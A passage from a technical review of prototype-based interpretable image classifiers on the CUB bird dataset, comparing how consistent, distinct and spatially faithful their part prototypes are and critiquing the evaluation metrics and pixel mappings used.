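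| With score aggregation and feature alignment | 70.6 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 68.1 | 72.0 |

On every backbone, more than half of the total rise comes from the revised ProtoPNet, before either new component is added. The revised model uses TesNet's inner-product similarity and Deformable ProtoPNet's loss for keeping the prototypes of a class orthogonal. It also shortens the prototype vectors to 64 numbers and changes some training settings. Huang and colleagues didn't test these changes one at a time, so we don't know which matters most.

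Score aggregation replaces ProtoPNet's final weighted sum, in which a match with a chipping sparrow prototype can lower the score for the field sparrow. This adds to the pressure on the prototype to ignore the wing that the two species share. Huang and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's last training stage gives some prototypes a negative weight for their own class, so that a good match counts against the species they are supposed to represent. In their network, the score for class *k* uses only the prototypes *P<sub>k</sub>* of that class:

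$$\text{score}_k = \sum_{j \in P_k} \tilde{w}_j\, g_j, \qquad \tilde{w}_j = \frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_{i \in P_k} e^{w_i}}$$

The weights are always positive and add up to 1 within each class. Training still discourages prototypes of parts that classes share, because a chipping sparrow prototype that matches a field sparrow raises the wrong class's score, and the loss still includes ProtoPNet's separation cost. This pressure seems weaker than before, though. With ResNet34, the average prototype resembled 3.9 prototypes from other classes before the change and 8.5 after it (cosine similarity above 0.6). Consistency rose by 5.8 to 14.6 points, depending on the backbone, and accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

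### Keeping deep features in place

A measuring box is of little use unless the vector at each grid position describes the corresponding place in the photograph. Deep layers combine information from large areas, so the vectors for a wing and the branch beside it may become nearly identical, while shallow layers draw on much smaller areas and keep the two vectors distinct.

The second component, shallow-deep feature alignment, trains the deep layer to reproduce the shallow layer's pattern of similarities. The shallow map has 56 by 56 positions. Huang and colleagues join each 8 by 8 block into one long vector, which leaves 49 vectors, one for each position of the 7 by 7 deep map. They then calculate the cosine similarity between every two positions within each map. With *t<sub>ij</sub>* for the similarity between positions *i* and *j*, the alignment loss is

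$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{49^2} \sum_{i=1}^{49} \sum_{j=1}^{49} \max\left(\left|t_{ij}^{\text{deep}} - t_{ij}^{\text{shallow}}\right| - \gamma,\; 0\right)$$

The shallow similarities are fixed targets, and differences of up to γ = 0.1 add nothing to the sum. If the wing and the branch have a similarity of 0.3 in the shallow map and 0.9 in the deep map, the pair adds 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

Adding this loss to score aggregation raised consistency by another 2.0 to 6.1 points, but the evidence that it works for the intended reason is mixed. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the shallow and deep patterns agree. Agreement rose from 12.4% to 70.8% with ResNet34 and only from 9.8% to 30.5% with VGG19, yet consistency rose more with VGG19 (6.1 points) than with ResNet34 (3.1 points). In their supplement, reducing γ from 0.25 to 0.05 raised consistency by 3 to 4 points on three backbones and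 lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

The improvement extends beyond birds. On PartImageNet, the full network's consistency is 2 to 17 points higher than TesNet's, depending on the backbone, though the scores are lower than on CUB-200-2011, at 34.5 to 55.3.

### Prototypes from an ordinary classifier

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, trained an ordinary bird classifier and then split its final layer into prototypes instead of training the prototypes.

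In such a classifier, each species has one vector **v**, and its score is the average inner product between **v** and the feature vectors at all positions. Tan and colleagues write **v** as a sum of a few prototypes. They first apply non-negative matrix factorisation to the features of the species' photographs. This method approximates every feature vector as a sum of a few shared vectors, without negative numbers, so the shared vectors can't cancel each other out and tend to correspond to parts such as the head, wing and belly. They scale these vectors to come as close to **v** as possible, then divide what is left over among them:

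$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\alpha_i \mathbf{p}_i + \mathbf{r}_i\right)$$

Here **p**<sub>i</sub> is a shared vector, α<sub>i</sub> is its scale and **r**<sub>i</sub> is the portion of the remainder added to it. Each portion is chosen so that its activation map resembles that of the shared vector. The sum equals **v** exactly, so the new network makes the same predictions as the original classifier.

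With three prototypes per species, consistency is 62.3 on ResNet34 and between 49.7 and 65.2 on the other four backbones. Tan and colleagues call the revised ProtoPNet of Huang and colleagues (52.9 on ResNet34) the fair comparison. Huang and colleagues' full network is more consistent on all five backbones but less stable on four of them. Still, the result shows that a classifier trained without any prototype loss can have features organised well enough by body part to beat most of the older prototype networks.

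One reason for caution is that much of the classification depends on the remainder. On ImageNet with ResNet34, the three scaled vectors per class reach 16.4% accuracy without it and 75.1% with it. A prototype can therefore be located on the head while most of what distinguishes the class comes from the remainder, which Tan and colleagues only fitted to have a similar map.

The class score also averages over the whole activation map, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the peak. The consistency score is based on the peak, which is one of the 49 positions averaged, so a consistent peak describes less of the evidence than it would in ProtoPNet. Tan and colleagues present the averaging as an advantage because the maps add up exactly to the class score, which does help someone reading the whole map.

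### Prototypes as averages of patches

Zhu and colleagues also rely on existing features, from a frozen DINOv2 backbone. They first separate the bird from the background automatically, then assign every bird patch in a species' photographs to one of that species' prototypes, requiring each prototype to receive about the same number of patches. Each prototype is a running average of its patches, and training updates it only by recalculating this average. In the second stage, which trains on species labels, the prototypes stay fixed, and the extra loss pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype and away from the others.

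Giving each prototype an equal share of the patches prevents one prototype from taking most of them. Without the constraints on assignment, first-stage consistency is 4.1 and accuracy is 9.3%. The equal shares probably also have a drawback, because bird parts differ in size. A large wing may be split between two prototypes, while the beak shares one with the rest of the head.

Removing the background matters even more for the fully trained network. According to Zhu and colleagues' supplement, its consistency is 66.4 with this step and 29.7 without it, while its accuracy is 90.8% and 88.4%. Two other ways of finding the bird gave lower consistency scores, 51.0 and 61.9.

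### Channels that compete for positions

*OPAL* (2026) describes a network that needs neither a separate prototype stage nor extra loss terms. It converts the backbone's output into 1,000 channels, five for each CUB species, and each channel serves as the activation map of one prototype. At every position (*u*, *v*), the channels compete through a softmax, which turns the raw values *G* into shares that add up to 1:

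$$A_k(u,v) = \frac{e^{G_k(u,v)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{G_j(u,v)}}$$

The network keeps each channel's largest share and rescales these 1,000 numbers to length 1. It then predicts the species whose fixed target is closest. Each species' target has equal values in its own five channels and zeros elsewhere, which favours matches in all five. If the values in those five channels form a vector of length *r*, its similarity to the target is *r* when the values are equal, but only *r*/√5, or about 0.45*r*, when only one is non-zero.

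Making prototypes compete through a softmax strongly reduces duplication. *OPAL* defines a collapse score that is 0% when a species' five prototypes peak in five different grid cells and 100% when they all peak in the same cell. On CUB, the average score is 77.3% without the softmax, or about two different cells per photograph, and 1.7% with it.

The finished network has a consistency of 50.5 and a stability of 75.9. *OPAL* also reports both scores for a version that lacks the softmax and uses the average of each channel instead of its maximum:

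| Version | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without softmax and maximum | 40.3 | 65.1 | 85.0 |
| Complete network | 50.5 | 75.9 | 85.6 |

Accuracy hardly changes, while both scores drop by more than 10 points. The difference is larger in Zhu and colleagues' background experiment, where consistency falls by 37 points and accuracy by 2.4. These results are good evidence that consistency measures something accuracy doesn't.

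The size of the drop in *OPAL*'s experiment is harder to interpret. The peak has no special role in a network that averages its channels, so a test of where the peak falls is less suited to that network. Testing the softmax and the maximum separately would help.

### Part masks as a training signal

Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025), in *LucidPPN*, trained prototypes to land on particular parts. LucidPPN has two branches, one that processes a greyscale photograph and one that processes only colours, so that users can see whether a match depends on colour. The masks come from PDiscoNet, a separate network that divides each photograph into a chosen number of parts. The first prototype of every species corresponds to PDiscoNet's first part, the second to its second part, and so on. The loss that enforces this is

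$$L_D = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{BCE}(Z_k, T_k)$$

where *Z<sub>k</sub>* is the greyscale branch's activation map for prototype *k* of the correct species, *T<sub>k</sub>* is PDiscoNet's mask for part *k*, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy, averaged over positions. It is low when the map is close to 1 inside the mask and close to 0 outside.

*OPAL* reports a consistency of 71.2 for LucidPPN, the highest of the seven networks it compares. It suggests that the masks may partly explain this, which seems right, because the loss trains each prototype to match the same part in every photograph, and the consistency score measures almost exactly that.

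LucidPPN's consistency score of 71.2 is a legitimate measure of how well its prototypes keep to human-labelled parts. PDiscoNet learns from species labels alone, so neither network has seen CUB's part labels. PDiscoNet's parts may not match the ones people marked, and a network trained to follow poor masks would get a poor consistency score.

LucidPPN's 71.2 is weaker evidence that its prototype design is better than PIP-Net's or OPAL's, because those networks had no masks to learn from. PDiscoNet's losses already favour distinct, consistent parts. Scoring its part maps directly would show how much of the 71.2 comes from PDiscoNet, and training the other networks with the same masks would make the comparison fair. PIP-Net's altered patch pairs and PINet's rough feature maps give them a similar advantage on stability.

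Masks can also impose a location that lacks the useful evidence. Pach and colleagues found that without the mask loss, LucidPPN's prototypes collapse onto the single most descriptive part and accuracy falls. Increasing the loss's weight kept improving the overlap with the masks but eventually reduced accuracy. The mask loss doesn't explain LucidPPN's modest accuracy of 81.5%, however, since a single-branch version that uses masks and full-colour photographs reaches 86.6%.

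### Why the results don't form one ranking

The published results for the five newer networks differ in almost every condition that affects the scores:

| Network | Backbone | Grid | Prototypes per species | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet34 | 7 × 7 | 10 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | ResNet34 | 7 × 7 | 3 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 82.3 |
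| Zhu and colleagues | DINOv2 ViT-B | 16 × 16 | 5 | 66.4 | 83.0 | 90.8 |
| *OPAL* | ConvNeXt-tiny | 7 × 7 | 5 | 50.5 | 75.9 | 85.6 |
| Pach and colleagues | ConvNeXt-tiny | 28 × 28 | 12 | 71.2 | 66.3 | 81.5 |

The twelve prototypes in the last row belong to the accuracy result, and *OPAL* doesn't give the number behind the other two scores.

The percentages also refer to different totals. A consistency of 70.6 with ten prototypes per species means about seven consistent prototypes per species, while 62.3 with three means about two. The results don't suggest that having fewer prototypes makes a high percentage easier to reach. Tan and colleagues report that their advantage grows with more prototypes, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, TesNet's consistency was higher with five prototypes per species than with three on all three backbones.

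Those experiments offer the best-controlled comparison because they use the same backbones for every network. With five prototypes per species, the consistency scores are:

| Network | DINOv2 ViT-B | DINOv2 ViT-S | DINO ViT-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TesNet | 58.6 | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 67.8 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 66.4 | 66.0 | 47.2 |

The ranking changes with the backbone, and TesNet, from 2021, is first on two of the three. A claim of a new best score therefore depends on which other networks are in the table. *OPAL* describes its network as second-best on both scores, but its list omits TesNet and the network from Huang and colleagues, which has a consistency of 62.1 even on ResNet152, the backbone used for several of the older scores in the list.

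### When every prototype lands on the head

If a network has ten prototypes for each species and all ten always land on the eye, its consistency score is 100. Its explanation for any prediction is then ten pictures of an eye, and a user learns nothing from the last nine.

A network can score as high on consistency when a species' prototypes nearly coincide as when they are more spread out. Zhu and colleagues trained Huang and colleagues' network on the larger DINOv2 backbone with three prototypes per species and again with five. Consistency was 67.8 both times, but the boxes of a species' prototypes overlapped by 74% on average with three prototypes and by 28% with five. If two of the three boxes coincided and the third was elsewhere, the average overlap would be only 33%, so in most photographs all three must have been in nearly the same place.

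The network's orthogonality loss doesn't prevent this. It makes the prototype vectors perpendicular to each other, but a feature vector can still be similar to several of them. A vector that points equally towards three orthogonal prototypes has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each, and all three may reach their maximum at that vector's position.

Zhu and colleagues introduced the distinctiveness score to measure such overlap. For each test photograph *x*, they place a box *R<sub>k</sub>(x)* around the peak of each of the *K* prototypes of the correct species. They compare every pair of boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

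$$\text{Distinctiveness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k<l} \text{IoU}\big(R_k(x), R_l(x)\big)$$

The score is 0 if the boxes always coincide and 1 (or 100%) if they never touch. It needs no part labels. The main results use boxes with sides of 56 pixels, a quarter of the image's width.

Anyone who reimplements the score should follow this formula rather than the pseudo-code in Zhu and colleagues' supplement. The pseudo-code also compares each box with itself, which would limit the score to 80% with five prototypes and 67% with three. Several published values are above 95%, so Zhu and colleagues can't have calculated them that way.

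These are the results on the larger DINOv2 backbone:

| Network | Prototypes per species | Consistency | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPool | 5 | 29.3 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 3 | 36.3 | 41.2 | 90.7 |
| TesNet | 5 | 58.6 | 81.9 | 90.4 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 3 | 67.8 | 25.7 | 89.7 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 5 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 3 | 61.2 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
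| Zhu and colleagues' network | 5 | 66.4 | 94.5 | 90.8 |

Zhu and colleagues' network is slightly less consistent than Huang and colleagues' but much more varied, and this is its clearest advantage.

Distinctiveness has the opposite weakness to consistency, since prototypes scattered over the background can score very well. Without background removal, Zhu and colleagues' own network scores 94.2 on distinctiveness but 29.7 on consistency. Distinctiveness also measures how far apart prototypes are, not whether they fall on different parts. Two prototypes at opposite ends of one wing count as fully distinct, while one on the beak and one on the crown may count as largely redundant. A more direct check would use CUB's part labels to count how many different parts a species' consistent prototypes cover.

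More variety isn't always better, either. If two sparrows differ only in their head markings, an accurate explanation may need several prototypes on the head. *OPAL*'s pictures suggest that some prototypes become uninformative when a network has more of them than a species has useful features. With ten per class, most still match informative regions, but a few match uninformative areas or the background.

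### How much of the bird do the prototypes cover?

Zhu and colleagues added a comprehensiveness score to catch prototypes that are distinct but miss the bird. They rescale each prototype's activation map to run from 0 to 1, keep the area above a threshold τ, and combine these areas for all the prototypes of the correct species. They then compare the combined area with the bird's outline, which CUB also provides:

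$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \text{IoU}\Big(F_x,\; \bigcup_{k=1}^{K} H_k(x)\Big)$$

*F<sub>x</sub>* is the area of the bird in photograph *x*, and *H<sub>k</sub>(x)* is the area above the threshold for prototype *k*.

| Network | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 7.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 29.3 | 20.0 | 10.4 |
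| TesNet | 43.2 | 29.4 | 10.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 73.6 | 61.9 | 32.1 |

The models rank in the same order at every threshold, but a score is meaningful only with its threshold. TesNet's lead over Huang and colleagues' network is 14 points at a threshold of 0.6 and almost disappears at 0.8. Zhu and colleagues say that Huang and colleagues' network uses a DenseNet161 backbone here and DINOv2 in the main table, but they report a distinctiveness of 72.12 in both places, so one of the backbone labels may be wrong.

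A single prototype that responds to the whole bird would get a perfect comprehensiveness score without representing any part. Zhu and colleagues' training also resembles this test, much as LucidPPN's training resembles the consistency test. Zhu and colleagues' method assigns every patch of the bird to a prototype and trains the patch to match it, so the loss rewards high coverage almost directly.

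Reporting consistency, distinctiveness and comprehensiveness together makes each weakness easier to spot. Ten prototypes that all match the same eye fail on distinctiveness, and prototypes that match scattered patches of background fail on consistency. Prototypes that each cover the whole bird also fail on distinctiveness, because they overlap.

### Do people understand the predictions better?

None of these scores involves users. Pach and colleagues tested 90 online workers, 30 for each of three networks: PIP-Net, LucidPPN and the single-branch version trained with part masks. Each worker answered ten questions. Each question showed the prototype evidence, without the numerical scores, for the two species the network ranked as most likely, and the worker had to guess which one the network had predicted.

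Workers who saw LucidPPN's explanations guessed significantly better than those who saw PIP-Net's, and better than chance. The single-branch version did about as well as LucidPPN, so Pach and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the part masks. This fits LucidPPN's higher consistency in *OPAL*'s comparison. PIP-Net's higher stability evidently wasn't enough to make its explanations easier to use than LucidPPN's.

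The masks also line up prototypes across species, so a worker can compare the two birds' heads, then their wings. The consistency score doesn't measure this pairing, and PIP-Net doesn't offer it. The workers may have benefited more from the pairing than from each prototype keeping to its part within a species. A study could separate the two effects by keeping the layout fixed and varying only the share of consistent prototypes.

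## Does the measuring box show what the network responded to?

The measuring box shows roughly where a network responded, but pixels outside it can also affect the match. The consistency, stability and purity scores all rely on the assumption that a position in the feature map corresponds to the same relative position in the photograph. How accurate this assumption is depends on the network, and replacing the rule that links positions to pixels can change a network's consistency score by 25 points.

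### From a grid position to a place in the photograph

The rule comes from ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues enlarged activation maps to draw pictures of prototypes, reasoning that a prototype's patch should be the one it activates most strongly on. A peak in the top right cell of the grid therefore means a match in the top right of the photograph. Huang and colleagues' measuring box uses the same pixel mapping.

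Carmichael and colleagues object that this mapping ignores how the network is built. Suppose a network swapped the rows and columns of its feature map just before comparing it with the prototypes. Its predictions would stay the same, because ProtoPNet keeps only the largest similarity, but a box in the top right corner would move to the bottom left. Enlarging the map also makes it look more precise than it is. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) notes that the grid has only 7 by 7 positions with ResNet50, so any smooth gradient in the enlarged picture is probably an artefact.

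Ordinary backbones mix information from different places, though they don't swap rows and columns. Each convolutional layer computes each value from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, so the receptive field (the set of pixels that can influence one position) grows with depth. According to Carmichael and colleagues, it covers on average 100% of the image in most of the backbones that earlier prototype networks used, and the smallest average was about 70%, for VGG19. In most of these networks, a vector in the top right corner can therefore depend on pixels in the bottom left.

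In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) used a tiny network to prove that a position in the feature map need not match its place in the image. The network has two convolutional layers, each copying the top left value of every 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The second layer moves two steps at a time, so a 3 by 3 pixel image becomes a 2 by 2 feature map. If only the top left pixel of the image is bright, only the bottom right position in the feature map is active, and enlarging the map puts the match in the wrong corner. They chose these weights to make the mapping fail, so the example doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way.

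### PixPNet: building the mapping from receptive fields

Carmichael and colleagues designed PixPNet to avoid the assumption. Their algorithm goes through a network layer by layer and records exactly which pixels feed into each position. For a match, they show the receptive field of the matching position. To draw a full heat map, they copy each position's similarity onto every pixel in its receptive field and keep the largest value where fields overlap.

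This helps only if the fields are small, because if a field covers the whole photograph, so does the explanation. Carmichael and colleagues therefore cut pretrained networks off at intermediate layers, trained each shortened network on a small subset of ImageNet, and looked for layers that combined good accuracy with small fields. In VGG13 cut off at its fourth pooling layer, the fields average 9.7% of the image, almost the same area as the measuring box. In VGG16 cut off at its fifth pooling layer, they average 52.5%.

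On uncropped CUB photographs, PixPNet's accuracy falls from 80.1% with fields of 70.4% to 72.9% with fields of 8.3%. Carmichael and colleagues tuned their networks on separate validation photographs. They found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its extensions had no validation set, and that in ProtoPNet's code, accuracy on the test photographs influenced training. The older accuracies may therefore be slightly too high.

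"Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks" describes PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts. This claim is reasonable for the VGG13 version, but less so for a version whose receptive field covers half of the photograph, because that area is much larger than a bird part.

### One network, two consistency scores

Carmichael and colleagues scored each trained network with both the original mapping and their own. They used a 72-pixel box both times, so only its location could differ. In each pair below, the score from the original mapping comes first.

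| Backbone | Average receptive field | Consistency | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 48.1 → 66.9 | 41.8 → 45.0 |
| ResNet18, second stage | 15.4% | 25.2 → 59.2 | 45.6 → 46.6 |
| VGG13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5% | 43.7 → 67.0 | 39.9 → 42.5 |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 44.1 → 69.5 | 42.4 → 51.6 |
| ResNet50, third stage | 69.8% | 53.5 → 47.9 | 42.7 → 62.0 |
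| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 45.8 → 47.6 | 46.0 → 64.2 |

VGG16's consistency score rises by 25.4 points, although its prototypes, activations and predictions are the same in both rounds. ResNet50's falls by 5.6 points. The score therefore measures a network and a pixel mapping together, and a low score can mean that the prototypes don't keep to the same bird part, that the boxes are in the wrong place, or both.

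A higher score doesn't prove that the new mapping is more accurate. Carmichael and colleagues tested accuracy separately, without part labels. They started from random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in the order of importance given by each heat map, until the prototype's similarity returned to its original value. A more accurate heat map should need fewer pixels. With VGG16, the new mapping needed 32.0% of the pixels and the original needed 55.5%. With ResNet50, the figures were 72.8% and 97.8%, so the new mapping did better on this test even though it lowered the consistency score.

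Some of the changes in the table probably come from what happens at the edges of the photograph. In VGG16, a full receptive field at the fifth pooling layer is 212 pixels wide, and the image's border cuts off much of it for most positions. The leftmost column of the grid is centred 16 pixels from the left edge, and its field extends from the edge to about 122 pixels, so the midpoint of the remaining field is at 61. Repeating this for all seven columns gives midpoints between 61 and 163, whereas the original mapping puts them between 16 and 208. (Fields cut off in this way cover 52.5% of the image on average, exactly the figure that Carmichael and colleagues report.)

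Their supplement describes the 72-pixel box as centred on the midpoint of the highlighted region. If they applied this to the cut-off fields, the new mapping moves every box towards the middle of the photograph. When the peak moves by one cell, the box then moves by 16 to 19 pixels in VGG16 instead of 32, and by as little as 5 in VGG19. Boxes that move less contain the same labels more often, which would raise stability most in the networks with the largest fields. The results in the table fit this prediction. Stability rises by 18 to 19 points for VGG19 and ResNet50, by 9 for VGG16, and by less than 5 for every network with smaller fields. If a network's fields all covered the whole image, every box would be in the exact centre and stability would be perfect.

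The edges can't explain the gain of 18.8 points for VGG13 at its fourth pooling layer, because they affect only the outermost positions there. The gain may come from how the original mapping draws a rectangle around the highest 5% of values in the enlarged map. If two distant places match almost equally well, the rectangle encloses both and its midpoint lies between them. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by centring the box on the highest value, so their procedure might have given VGG13 a higher score than 48.1.

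The same paper also lists PixPNet's score of 69.5 beside the published scores of older networks, including 63.1 for TesNet with DenseNet121. These scores don't show which network has the more consistent prototypes, because they were measured differently. Huang and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird and used the original mapping, with which PixPNet's VGG16 version scores only 44.1. Another difference is that Carmichael and colleagues merged left and right parts.

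### Changing only what lies outside the highlighted region

A receptive field shows which pixels can influence a match, but not how much they do. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this influence by changing the rest of the photograph. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest activation and drew the smallest rectangle containing the top 10% of values in its enlarged activation map. An algorithm then adjusted only the pixels outside the rectangle, over 40 steps, to lower the prototype's activation. The stability score instead measures the effect of noise added to the whole image.

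If the match depended only on the highlighted region, nothing would change. Let *b(x)* be the rectangle in photograph *x*, *g(x)* the prototype's activation, and *x̄* the altered photograph. The first measure, location change, is one minus the average overlap between the old and new rectangles:

$$\text{PLC} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{|b(x) \cap b(\bar{x})|}{|b(x) \cup b(\bar{x})|}$$

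Activation change is the average share of the activation that disappears:

$$\text{PAC} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{g(x) - g(\bar{x})}{g(x)}$$

The table gives both as percentages, along with accuracy on the altered photographs. In each pair, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for a training remedy described below.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Accuracy on altered photographs |
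| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

With ordinary training, ProtoPNet loses almost a quarter of its strongest activation when only the pixels outside the rectangle change. This percentage overstates the change, because ProtoPNet's similarity is very sensitive when a match is close. In the sparrow example from the first section, a loss of 23.7% would lower the head prototype's activation from 3.954 to about 3.0, still far above the competing Brewer's sparrow prototype's 0.31. That drop corresponds to a rise in squared distance from only 0.02 to 0.05. TesNet uses an inner product, which has no such steep region, so part of its apparent advantage may come from the formula. But TesNet also does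 better on a measure that doesn't depend on the scale. On average, 2.9 prototypes from other classes overtake the original one in TesNet, compared with 13.5 in ProtoPNet.

A location change of 24% is also modest if it is spread evenly over the photographs. For two rectangles of equal size, it corresponds to a sideways shift of about 14% of their width, or 10 pixels for a rectangle about as large as the measuring box. A labelled part would usually stay inside the box after such a shift. However, the average would be the same if the rectangle didn't move in 76% of photographs and moved to a place with no overlap in the rest. Sacha and colleagues plot the distribution of the values for ProtoPNet, but they don't count how often the rectangle moves to another bird part.

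The test may also understate how far changes to the background can move the rectangle. Its algorithm is designed to lower the activation, and an attack designed to move the rectangle might move it further. However, the total change to a pixel can be as large as 0.4, which on either of the usual pixel scales is well above the 8 brightness levels that Hoffmann and colleagues allowed. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to the influence that a background normally has. Schlinge and colleagues adapted the test to use mild random noise outside the box instead of an attack, which is better suited to measuring ordinary influence.

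### Training a network to rely on the highlighted region

Sacha and colleagues' remedy makes two changes to training. The first passes each training photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalises any difference between the two activation maps. This increases training time by about 40%. The second fills one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the photographs, which adds almost no training time.

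Random masking, the less demanding component, produces much of the improvement. For ProtoPNet, masking alone reduces activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raises accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. Adding the penalty at its highest setting reduces activation change further, to 1.7%, and halves the location change that remains after masking. TesNet did best overall with masking alone. ProtoPool hardly benefits from either component, and Sacha and colleagues suggest this may be because its focal similarity already favours matches in a small area. They used the test results to select the best of nine variants for each network, so the table slightly overstates the benefit of the remedy.

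Changing the backbone can also help. With VGG16 instead of ResNet34, the ordinary ProtoPNet has an activation change of 7.0% and a location change of 17.9%. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to VGG's narrower receptive field, which fits the reasoning behind PixPNet. However, the two backbones also differ in other ways.

They didn't compute consistency scores for the retrained networks. Better alignment would make the consistency score easier to trust but wouldn't necessarily raise it, because a prototype that depends only on the highlighted region could still highlight the wing in one photograph and the belly in the next.

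### Results from 2026

Janusz and colleagues ran the same test on ProtoQuant, their network with a frozen backbone, and compared it with two other recent networks, ProtoViT and InfoDisent.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-tiny | 11.72 | 6.80 | 87.92 → 86.19 |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-S | 20.30 | 0.07 | 85.21 → 84.86 |
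| ProtoViT | 21.68 | 2.92 | 85.40 → 82.80 |
| InfoDisent | 0.37 | 0.11 | 83.66 → 67.21 |

Accuracy barely drops for either ProtoQuant version, but the DeiT-S version shows almost no activation change while its location change is about as large as ProtoPNet's. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods of visualising activations. Another possible cause is how ProtoQuant scores a match. At each position, it applies a sharp softmax across the prototypes, which gives a clear best match a value close to 1. If several positions have values of 0.99 or more, a tiny change can move the peak from one to another while the maximum stays practically the same. In that case, the peak's location was never very informative, and the activation change is low partly because the score is already about as high as it can go.

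In contrast, InfoDisent's highlighted region and activation barely change, but its accuracy falls by 16 points. The test follows only the strongest prototype in each photograph, so that prototype can stay in place while others change enough to alter the prediction. For ProtoTree's results, Sacha and colleagues are a better source than Janusz and colleagues, whose newer table repeats ProtoPNet's numbers for ProtoTree in every column except location change.

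### How much influence comes from the centre?

The best defence of the original mapping is that the pixels in a receptive field don't all matter equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that in many cases their influence follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre and weak over most of the field. Central pixels have more influence because they can reach the output through many more paths than pixels at the edge. For example, after five layers with 3 by 3 filters, the field is 11 pixels wide, and its central pixel has 2,601 paths to the output while a corner pixel has one.

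In an ordinary convolutional network, the centre of the full receptive field is close to where the original mapping puts the peak. For the leftmost column of VGG16's grid, the influence should be strongest around 16 pixels from the edge, as in the original mapping, rather than at 61, the midpoint of the cut-off field. Carmichael and colleagues accept the general argument and give central pixels more weight in their heat maps, but say this doesn't affect the location of the match. The argument doesn't extend to vision transformers, whose attention layers connect distant patches directly.

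Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested the original mapping on trained networks. They compared it with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), the pixel-tracing method that Schlinge and colleagues use for their boxes. For each method, they blackened the pixels that it ranked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the similarity remained on average. A lower value means that the method found pixels that matter more. They also counted how many of the highlighted patches were almost entirely background, with less than 5% of their area on the bird. These are the results for test photographs:

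| Network | Similarity left: original mapping | PRP | Random pixels | Background patches: original mapping | PRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 23.3% | 16.6% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 51.9% | 0.5% |

For ProtoPNet, the original mapping is much better than chance and only somewhat worse than PRP. For ProtoTree, it is barely better than chance. More than half of ProtoTree's patches seem to show background with the original mapping, but almost none do when PRP locates them. A user who trusted the original pictures would conclude that the network recognises branches and sky when it is mostly using the bird.

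Part of this contrast comes from the photographs, because Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped them to the bird for ProtoPNet but not for ProtoTree. In a crop, even a badly placed patch is likely to land on the bird. ProtoTree's mapping also uses only the peak of the activation map, as the measuring box does. Misplaced boxes may therefore partly explain why ProtoTree came last in both the consistency and purity comparisons. The consistency comparison used cropped photographs, though, so this problem should be smaller there.

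PRP isn't a perfect reference either. When Carmichael and colleagues tested it by restoring pixels, it did better than the original mapping on ResNet18 but slightly worse on ResNet50. The two teams used different networks, and one removed pixels while the other added them. Both procedures produce images unlike anything the networks saw in training.

Xu-Darme and colleagues also estimated how many pixels a match depends on, using PRP to rank the pixels. In the prototypes' own source photographs, blackening less than 2% of the image removes 80% of the similarity for ProtoPNet with ResNet50. For ProtoPNet with VGG19 and for ProtoTree, the same drop requires blackening about 7%. Both areas are smaller than the measuring box, which covers 10%, even though the theoretical receptive fields cover most or all of the image. But the important pixels may be scattered, and matches are less concentrated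 in test photographs, where blackening the top 2% leaves more similarity than in the source photographs (an average of 0.61 against 0.31 for ProtoPNet with ResNet50).

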